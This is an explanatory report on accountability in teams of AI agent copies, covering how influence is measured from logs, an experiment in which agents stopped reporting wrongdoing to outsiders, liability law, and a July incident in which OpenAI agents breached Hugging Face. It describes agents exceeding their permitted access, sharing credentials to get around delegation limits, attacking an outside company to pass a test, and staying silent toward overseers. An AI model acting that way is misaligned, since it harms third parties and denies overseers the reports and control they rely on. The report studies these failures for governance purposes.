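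The busiest agent is not always the most influential. In some of Destefanis and Aste's eight-agent teams, the specification was split into only four parts, so four agents received none of it. Those four sent 62% of the messages because they had to ask the others for everything. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) found that hubs dominated the network on Moltbook, but few agents replied to one another, so a hub may have been widely read without directing anyone.

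Wijk and colleagues tried to measure influence by having agents match important messages with their readers' traces and rate how much each message changed the reader's behaviour. On the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the board's traffic concerned Hugging Face, compared with about 90% of the messages rated most important. The researchers also traced chains of assignments back to the agents that started them.

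These methods depend on what the records include and how researchers classify it. Destefanis and Aste's network misses files that agents opened through the command line. In Avalon-M1, use of the shared archive could count as coordination or as ordinary work. The average agent spent 21% of its time coordinating if archive use is counted, and 13% if it isn't. The choice also affected how much better a tree described the company than a fully connected network did.

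The format of the records is another obstacle. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) notes that popular frameworks for agent teams log events differently and may not record which agents communicated with each other. Researchers then have to infer those links from what the agents did. Tools for recovering workflows from business records exist, but they are designed for orderly logs, and few researchers have adapted the approach to language-model teams.

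### Refusing without reporting

Observers would need to search less if agents reported the problems they saw. Zarov and colleagues tested whether Avalon-M1 would do so in three scenarios, with 30 runs for each of ten versions of the model saved between steps 50 and 200 of its training.

In the takeover scenario, agents could remove a human committee's control or report concerns to an independent inspector-general. In the whistleblowing scenario, a company wanted its engineers to sign a falsified safety report about a dangerous product, and the engineers could inform a regulator. In the third scenario, modelled on the July incident, other agents set up by the researchers pressed the team to join a cyberattack. Team members could alert the people running the evaluation.

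| Scenario | Harmful action | Reporting at step 50 | Lowest level | Reporting at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | No agent took control | 100% of runs | 7% or less from step 100 | 7% or less |
| Whistleblowing | At least 99% of engineers refused to sign | 68% of engineers | 36–38% at steps 165–170 | 53% of engineers |
| Cyberattack | No agent joined | 77% of runs | 0% from step 186 | 0% of runs |

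In two of the scenarios, the agents kept refusing to do harm but largely stopped telling outsiders about it. Zarov and colleagues call this *insularity*. In the takeover scenario, a run counted as reporting if any of its eight agents reported a concern. If the agents decided independently, a rate of 7% per run would mean each agent had less than a 1% chance of reporting.

Agents' failure to recognize the problem does not explain most of the decline. In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent considered alerting the evaluation team in at least 97% of runs up to step 180, even though almost no teams were sending an alert by then. The share of runs in which an agent considered it then fell to 70% at step 200.

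The whistleblowing results showed a different pattern. The reporting rate fell by almost half, returned to 68% at step 190 and then dropped to 53%. The difference between steps 50 and 200 was not statistically significant.

Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it. Agents earned rewards for work inside the company, so they may have learned to ignore anyone outside. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why whistleblowing recovered under the same rewards. Each engineer had to decide personally whether to sign a document, and so may have felt more responsible than agents in the other scenarios.

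The experiment did not isolate the cause of the fall in reporting. Zarov and colleagues did not train a comparison version with rewards for reporting, or a single agent on the same tasks. All the results come from one training run, and the earliest version tested had already completed a quarter of it. The agents urging the attack also ran on a different version of the model in the last three tests, but reporting had already fallen to 3% or less by then. Zarov and colleagues note that earlier work on single agents also found less whistleblowing when tasks were more complex or offered alternatives to reporting. A shared reward may therefore not be necessary for reporting to fall.

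In 1985, Janet Near and Marcia Miceli similarly treated recognizing wrongdoing and reporting it as separate steps in human whistleblowing. Employees may stay silent because they fear losing their jobs, which copies don't have, or because they doubt that anyone will act. Some agents in the July incident thought they had nobody to tell. In the Avalon-M1 scenarios, there was someone to tell, but most teams still stopped reporting in two of the scenarios.

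Copies' decisions may also vary less than employees' do. Suppose each of 1,000 employees has a 0.5% chance of reporting a crime, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is over 99%. If 1,000 copies all make the same decision, the chance stays at 0.5%. Real copies are somewhere in between because their contexts differ, but a large team of them is less likely to include the one unusual member outsiders often rely on. A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that a team of copies has done nothing wrong.

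Zarov and colleagues plan to try rewarding agents for reporting to people outside the company. A useful test would also include harmless situations, because an agent rewarded for every report could learn to raise false alarms, and observers would again have too much to read.

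## Who answers for what the organization does

A complete record can show which agent did something harmful and still leave nobody accountable. Accountability requires that someone can find out who did what, that some person or body has to explain it, and that someone can correct or punish whoever was responsible. An employee who causes harm at work usually meets all three requirements. In a team of copies, the requirements may involve different parties. An instance may have done the harm, while a company has to explain it and only the firm that trained the weights can correct the fault.

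That firm is the *developer*. The *deployer* is the company that puts the model to use, and it usually chooses the harness, tools and permissions.

### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands*. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Blaming only the person at the top ignores what subordinates knew and chose, while blaming the whole organization lets each member escape blame. Thompson argued for judging individuals by what they contributed and excusing them to the extent that they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

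Suppose a clinic pays a software company to run a team of agents that looks after its files. The clinic's manager asks the orchestrator to cut the storage bill by a third before Friday. The orchestrator tells a lead to find data that no current project needs. The lead tells a subagent to delete everything in six folders that nobody has opened for a year. One folder holds old scans that the clinic is legally required to keep. The subagent deletes them, and doctors postpone a patient's treatment because they have no earlier scan for comparison.

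Nobody told anyone to delete medical records. The manager knew that scans had to be kept but not that the team would look in that folder. The subagent could see that the files were scans, but its brief, like many briefs, left out the rule about keeping them. The orchestrator and the lead knew neither the rule nor what the files were. Everyone in the chain could plead ignorance, though any of them could have asked. If they were all human staff, an inquiry could divide the blame among them. But three of the four are copies of one model, so nobody bears their share unless a person or company answers for them.

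Responsibility is harder to trace when agents from several companies work together. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user who lets an agent speed up a home internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself, which consult other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI reports that the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, the rest report that they stayed within their instructions, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection. A court cannot consider whether a person was careless until it can link that agent to whoever sent it.

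### Which unit can answer

| Candidate | Finding what it did | Getting an explanation | Correcting or punishing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | Possible if its trace survives | Possible if someone saved its context | Stopping it leaves identical copies running |
| Role | Requires a record of which instance held it | The current holder may know nothing about earlier ones | The deployer can rewrite its prompt or reduce its permissions |
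| Team | Requires the records of all its members | A lead may be able to give a single account | The deployer can reorganize it, but it has no money for damages |
| Model | Repeated tests can reveal a shared fault | Any copy can offer reasons, but none has a duty to | The developer can retrain it |
| Deployer | Records must link it to the agents | Courts and regulators can question its staff | It can pay damages and change the harness |
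| Developer | Tests must separate a fault in the weights from one in the harness | Courts and regulators can question its staff | It can pay damages and change the weights |

Punishing an instance is less useful than punishing any other unit, even though an instance is the easiest to blame. The subagent in the clinic may stop minutes after its last deletion, long before anyone notices that the scans are gone. If the harness saved its context, the deployer can restart it and ask why it acted, but the answer is a new output that may not describe what produced the original decision. The subagent has no pay or reputation to lose. Deleting it protects no one, because the next clinic's subagent starts from the same weights and may also treat "unopened for a year" as "unneeded".

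The same repetition makes a fault easier to correct. A developer can run the clinic's task a thousand times to see how often copies delete the scans. Once it corrects the weights, every copy running the new version has the fix, whereas no employer could retrain every clerk in an industry at once. A bad correction would spread just as widely.

The number of agents in a team depends on why they are being counted. *How to Count AIs* distinguishes *thin identity*, which ties an AI's action to the person responsible for it, from *thick identity*, which identifies a lasting agent with coherent goals that the law might deter. On the thick view, nine copies pursuing one aim could count as a single agent, while the three copies that Anthropic gave incompatible instructions about one program would count as three, even though they also shared weights.

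Roles complicate the count further. *Different senses in which two AIs can be the same*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers a model that is trained differently when it writes code than when it criticizes code. If the model can tell the two situations apart, it may follow a different pattern of behaviour in each, and it can be useful to treat the writer and the critic as two agents. Otherwise, it cannot behave differently in the two situations, and the distinction does not apply. An investigator who finds a fault in the critic therefore cannot assume that the writer has it too.

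### Is a deployer like an employer?

In US law, an employer is generally liable for harm that employees do within the scope of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. It is usually not liable when an employee pursues an independent course of conduct that serves none of the employer's purposes, though it can still be liable for its own carelessness in choosing or supervising that employee.

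This fits the clinic fairly well. The software company ran the team for profit, chose its permissions and could have monitored it, and the deletions were part of the assigned job. It fits the July incident less well. The agents attacked an outside company to pass a test OpenAI had given them, and a court might see that either as a misguided attempt to do the job or as a departure from it.

Two parties could also count as the copies' employer. The deployer gives the orders, but the developer shaped how the copies carry them out, rather like an agency that trains thousands of identical workers and hires them out. The employment analogy also leaves out the employee's own liability. Arbel and colleagues ask what would happen if an employee went on a murderous rampage and the law could punish only Walmart, never the employee. Walmart can't foresee or watch everything its staff do, whereas the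 employee knows the plan and can decide against it. They argue that people who use AI agents will often be in Walmart's position, so the law needs a way to influence the agents directly.

Present law places duties on persons. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, compares telling an AI to obey the law with telling a cow to do so, because neither currently has any legal duties to obey. O'Keefe wants agents designed to refuse illegal orders, which requires some account of which laws would apply to them.

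*How to Count AIs* proposes the *A-corp*, a company that people own and AIs run. It could own property, make contracts and be sued. No action would count as the company's without a digital certificate, which an AI manager would hold. The manager could give other agents limited permissions. A later summary, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), adds that the owners would have to identify themselves and publicly record any change of ownership. Since agents need money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, a manager would have reason to avoid paying damages and to keep agents with other goals from taking control. A-corps that managed this badly would run out of money.

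The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki had earlier argued that companies run by algorithms should be banned because they would mostly be useful for crime. Another worry is that people will use a legally responsible AI to escape responsibility themselves, though Antonia Waltermann, writing in *Technology and Regulation*, considers this a misconception. Disclosing owners would partly address this worry.

Better disclosure would not solve the problem of shared weights. Competition can favour careful A-corps only if they differ. If most of them run on one model, a fault in it may bankrupt one after another without the survivors being any more careful. Taking money from an A-corp also doesn't change the weights, so it works only if the model already adjusts its behaviour to protect the company's assets. A copy that missed the rule about scans would have had no reason to adjust.

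### Following authority down the chain

Simpler proposals leave people and companies responsible and try to improve the links between them and their agents. In 2024, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed *agent identifiers*, which would let others look up information about each running instance, such as who operates it. They compared this to aircraft, where an identifier picks out one particular Boeing 747 but also leads to information about others of the same type. If a copy of a model caused harm, an investigator would need to identify the instance to find out what happened, and its type to find out which other copies could do the same.

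People who want to avoid liability have reason to leave identifiers off their agents. Arbel and colleagues note that starting another instance is vastly easier than stealing a person's identity, so producing an unmarked agent takes almost no effort. Websites and other services could refuse agents without identifiers, but this would make it easier to track the people who use them. An identifier also helps little if nobody kept the trace of the instance it belonged to.

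*Signed records of delegation* show how authority reached an agent. In each record, the delegating party specifies whom it is authorizing, to do what, with which resources and until when, then signs the record with a cryptographic key. The subagent must present the whole chain of records before the file system acts, and each record can only narrow the permission granted in the previous one. If the clinic's manager had excluded medical records at the start, neither the orchestrator nor the lead could have extended the permission to cover them. The file system would have refused the deletion even though no agent knew the rule.

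The protection works only if the manager thought to exclude them. Otherwise the whole chain is valid and provides only good evidence of how the mistake happened. A valid signature also doesn't prove authority, as with the July agents' signatures, so the check has to take place at the resource, in software that the agents don't control.

A deployer can also limit how many levels down agents can pass authority. If each agent may start ten others, two levels below the orchestrator allow up to 110 subagents, and three allow up to 1,110. A limit of two levels keeps the chain of delegation short enough for a person to follow. But if the job needs more than 110 subagents, each manager must direct more of them, which brings back the overload that middle layers relieve. Agents can also get around the limit by sharing credentials, as they did in July.

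A named human owner gives outsiders someone to question. For example, the agent system described in Waites's *Artificial Organisations* drafted that paper, under human direction across roughly 500 separate writing projects. Waites still insisted on human authorship because authors answer for whether the work is correct and credits others properly, which the software can't do.

One person can read a paper and then answer for it, but can't answer for 1,000 agents in the same sense. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has described how a human operator can become a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame for a system they barely controlled. Anyone named as the owner of a team of agents should therefore also have the power to stop it, records that show what it is doing, and enough time to use both.

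Dochkina proposes dividing decisions into three rings, giving people more control over the purpose of the work and agents more control over the method. People alone would set the mission, the values and the agents' right to abstain. The agents could propose changes to metrics, governance and audits, but people would have to approve them. The agents would control technical matters such as batch sizes, thresholds and how they coordinate, and could test alternatives on their own.

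Dochkina acknowledges that the framework is theoretical. The experiments on protocols compared ways of choosing roles and did not test who should approve what. The line is also hard to draw. The clinic's rule to delete files that nobody had opened for a year looks like a threshold, which would place it in the agents' own ring, but it determined which patients kept their records. In the sepsis task, a threshold could determine who received treatment. Sorting decisions by potential harm, as well as by whether they concern ends or means, would give a person the decision on such thresholds.

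### Developers or deployers

The case for holding developers liable is stronger for copies than for most products. Suppose 1,000 companies use the clinic's model to manage files. At each one, the deletion fault has a 0.1% chance per year of causing $500,000 of harm. Each company's expected loss is $500 a year, so none would pay $200,000 to correct the fault, even if it could change the weights. The expected loss across all the companies is $500,000 a year, so the correction would be worthwhile for a developer liable for that harm. The developer may also hear about accidents at many companies, while each deployer probably knows only about its own.

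If each company could instead keep deleted files for 30 days for $10 a year, and that were long enough to notice the mistake, the total would be $10,000 a year, far less than the correction. Holding deployers liable would give them a reason to keep the files. They also know which files matter, and they decide what agents can delete. Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments on sepsis strengthen the case for deployer liability, since naming a safety lead and writing a safety document greatly changed what teams did without changing the weights. A developer that pays for every accident would have to cover those caused by organizations it did not design and may not be able to see.

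The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted a template for a state bill that would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or a lack of human control. The bill would also void contracts that require others to cover the developer's liability. The bill would not apply to the clinic's patient, whose injury is serious but not catastrophic.

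The institute's product liability bill is closer to that case. It treats the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else has substantially altered the model, and it allows *joint and several liability* among the companies involved, so a victim can recover the full amount from any liable party. If the software company were 80% at fault but bankrupt, the developer could have to pay the whole $500,000. Supporters would rather place that risk on a company that profits from the model than on an injured patient, but the developer may have to pay for someone else's carelessness. The exception for altered models also fits teams poorly, because a deployer can create a dangerous organization without changing the weights.

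Opponents of strict liability argue that it would slow innovation. LawAI, a legal research institute, replies in a commentary on a 2024 bill that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so worthwhile systems should still be profitable. But a developer's revenue reflects only part of the benefit to society. A developer that had to pay the whole cost of accidents might withdraw a model from clinics even if it did more good than harm there. Developers that release their weights face a further difficulty because they cannot make anyone install a corrected version.

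In his 2025 draft statute, Dean Ball objects to a patchwork of state rules on how developers design and train models, but leaves states free to govern how people use them, including through ordinary liability law. This would put more legal pressure on deployers. Congress has considered protecting developers more directly. According to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025), Senator Cynthia Lummis's bill offered developers a shield from lawsuits if they disclosed information about their models' training and specifications.

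Neither side's argument covers every accident, so the cause should matter. If copies delete the scans under many different harnesses, the developer is in the best position to prevent it, but if they do so only under the software company's harness, the deployer is. An expert could test this for a court, but only with the original traces and access to the weights. A duty to preserve both would help whichever side the law favours.

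### The law in December 2026

No federal law in the United States settles who pays when an AI agent causes harm, but victims can bring ordinary claims, such as negligence, product liability or breach of contract. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that it was not careless or that someone else was at fault.

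The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A person injured by a defective product will not have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. The European Commission withdrew a proposed companion directive on AI liability in 2025.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports on three proposals before the US Congress to regulate the most advanced AI. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The clinic's patient is a third party, so this would probably help the patient more than the clinic, which was using the system itself. A court would still have to decide what "unintended" means when a lead intended to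 delete files but nobody intended to delete medical records.

The draft would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, although most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. All three would leave stronger state laws in place and let the government block dangerous models.

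Other federal proposals divide responsibility differently:

| Proposal | Who would bear more liability | How |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (2025) | Developers | Product liability claims for defective design, failure to warn and similar faults |
| Trump America AI Act (discussion draft, March 2026) | Developers and deployers | A duty to prevent foreseeable harm |
| Senate talks (September 2026) | Developers | The commerce secretary could ask for proof of reasonable steps to prevent harm |
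| CLAIM Act (October 2026) | Developers | Third parties could sue more easily |

The descriptions come from a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, Stone's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), and Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

Anita Srinivasan (2026), in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that emerging liability rules assume a single agent, while orchestrators now pass work to agents built by different companies. A team of copies avoids part of this problem because it has only one developer, but a rule written for a single agent would still not account for how the team is organized.

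### What OpenAI has answered for

OpenAI developed and deployed the agents in the July incident and set their task, so it was clear which company should explain what happened. Within days of the disclosure, AI executives were publicly asking how the agents had justified their behaviour, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI promised a technical report and published it five weeks after admitting its models' involvement.

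OpenAI wrote in August that the incident "should never have occurred" and that its own safeguards and handling of early warnings had contributed to it. It also described the agents' behaviour as "dangerous actions that no human directed". These statements are compatible, since a company can fail to prevent something it never ordered. OpenAI did not say in either statement whether it accepts legal liability.

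The account also shows a problem of many hands among OpenAI's staff. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining internet access it should not have had. The leaders who handled the outage in early July did not know about the board or understand its significance, and the cybersecurity tests resumed. OpenAI had monitors that read agents' reasoning but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

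OpenAI says it is setting clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These rules give specific people the power to act, which the staff who saw the warning in May may have lacked.

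Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. He asked OpenAI for the details of the attack and for $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI has since published many of the details.

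Criminal liability would be harder to establish. A critic quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* accused OpenAI of recklessness but pointed out that hacking is a crime only if someone does it knowingly. Hundreds of agents knew about the attack while it was happening, but an agent is not a person in law. In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, a US appeals court allowed a jury to treat the combined knowledge of separate employees as the bank's own. Combining what OpenAI's staff knew might still not show knowledge of the attack, because the warning in May concerned a message board and internet access and came weeks before any agent entered Hugging Face's systems.
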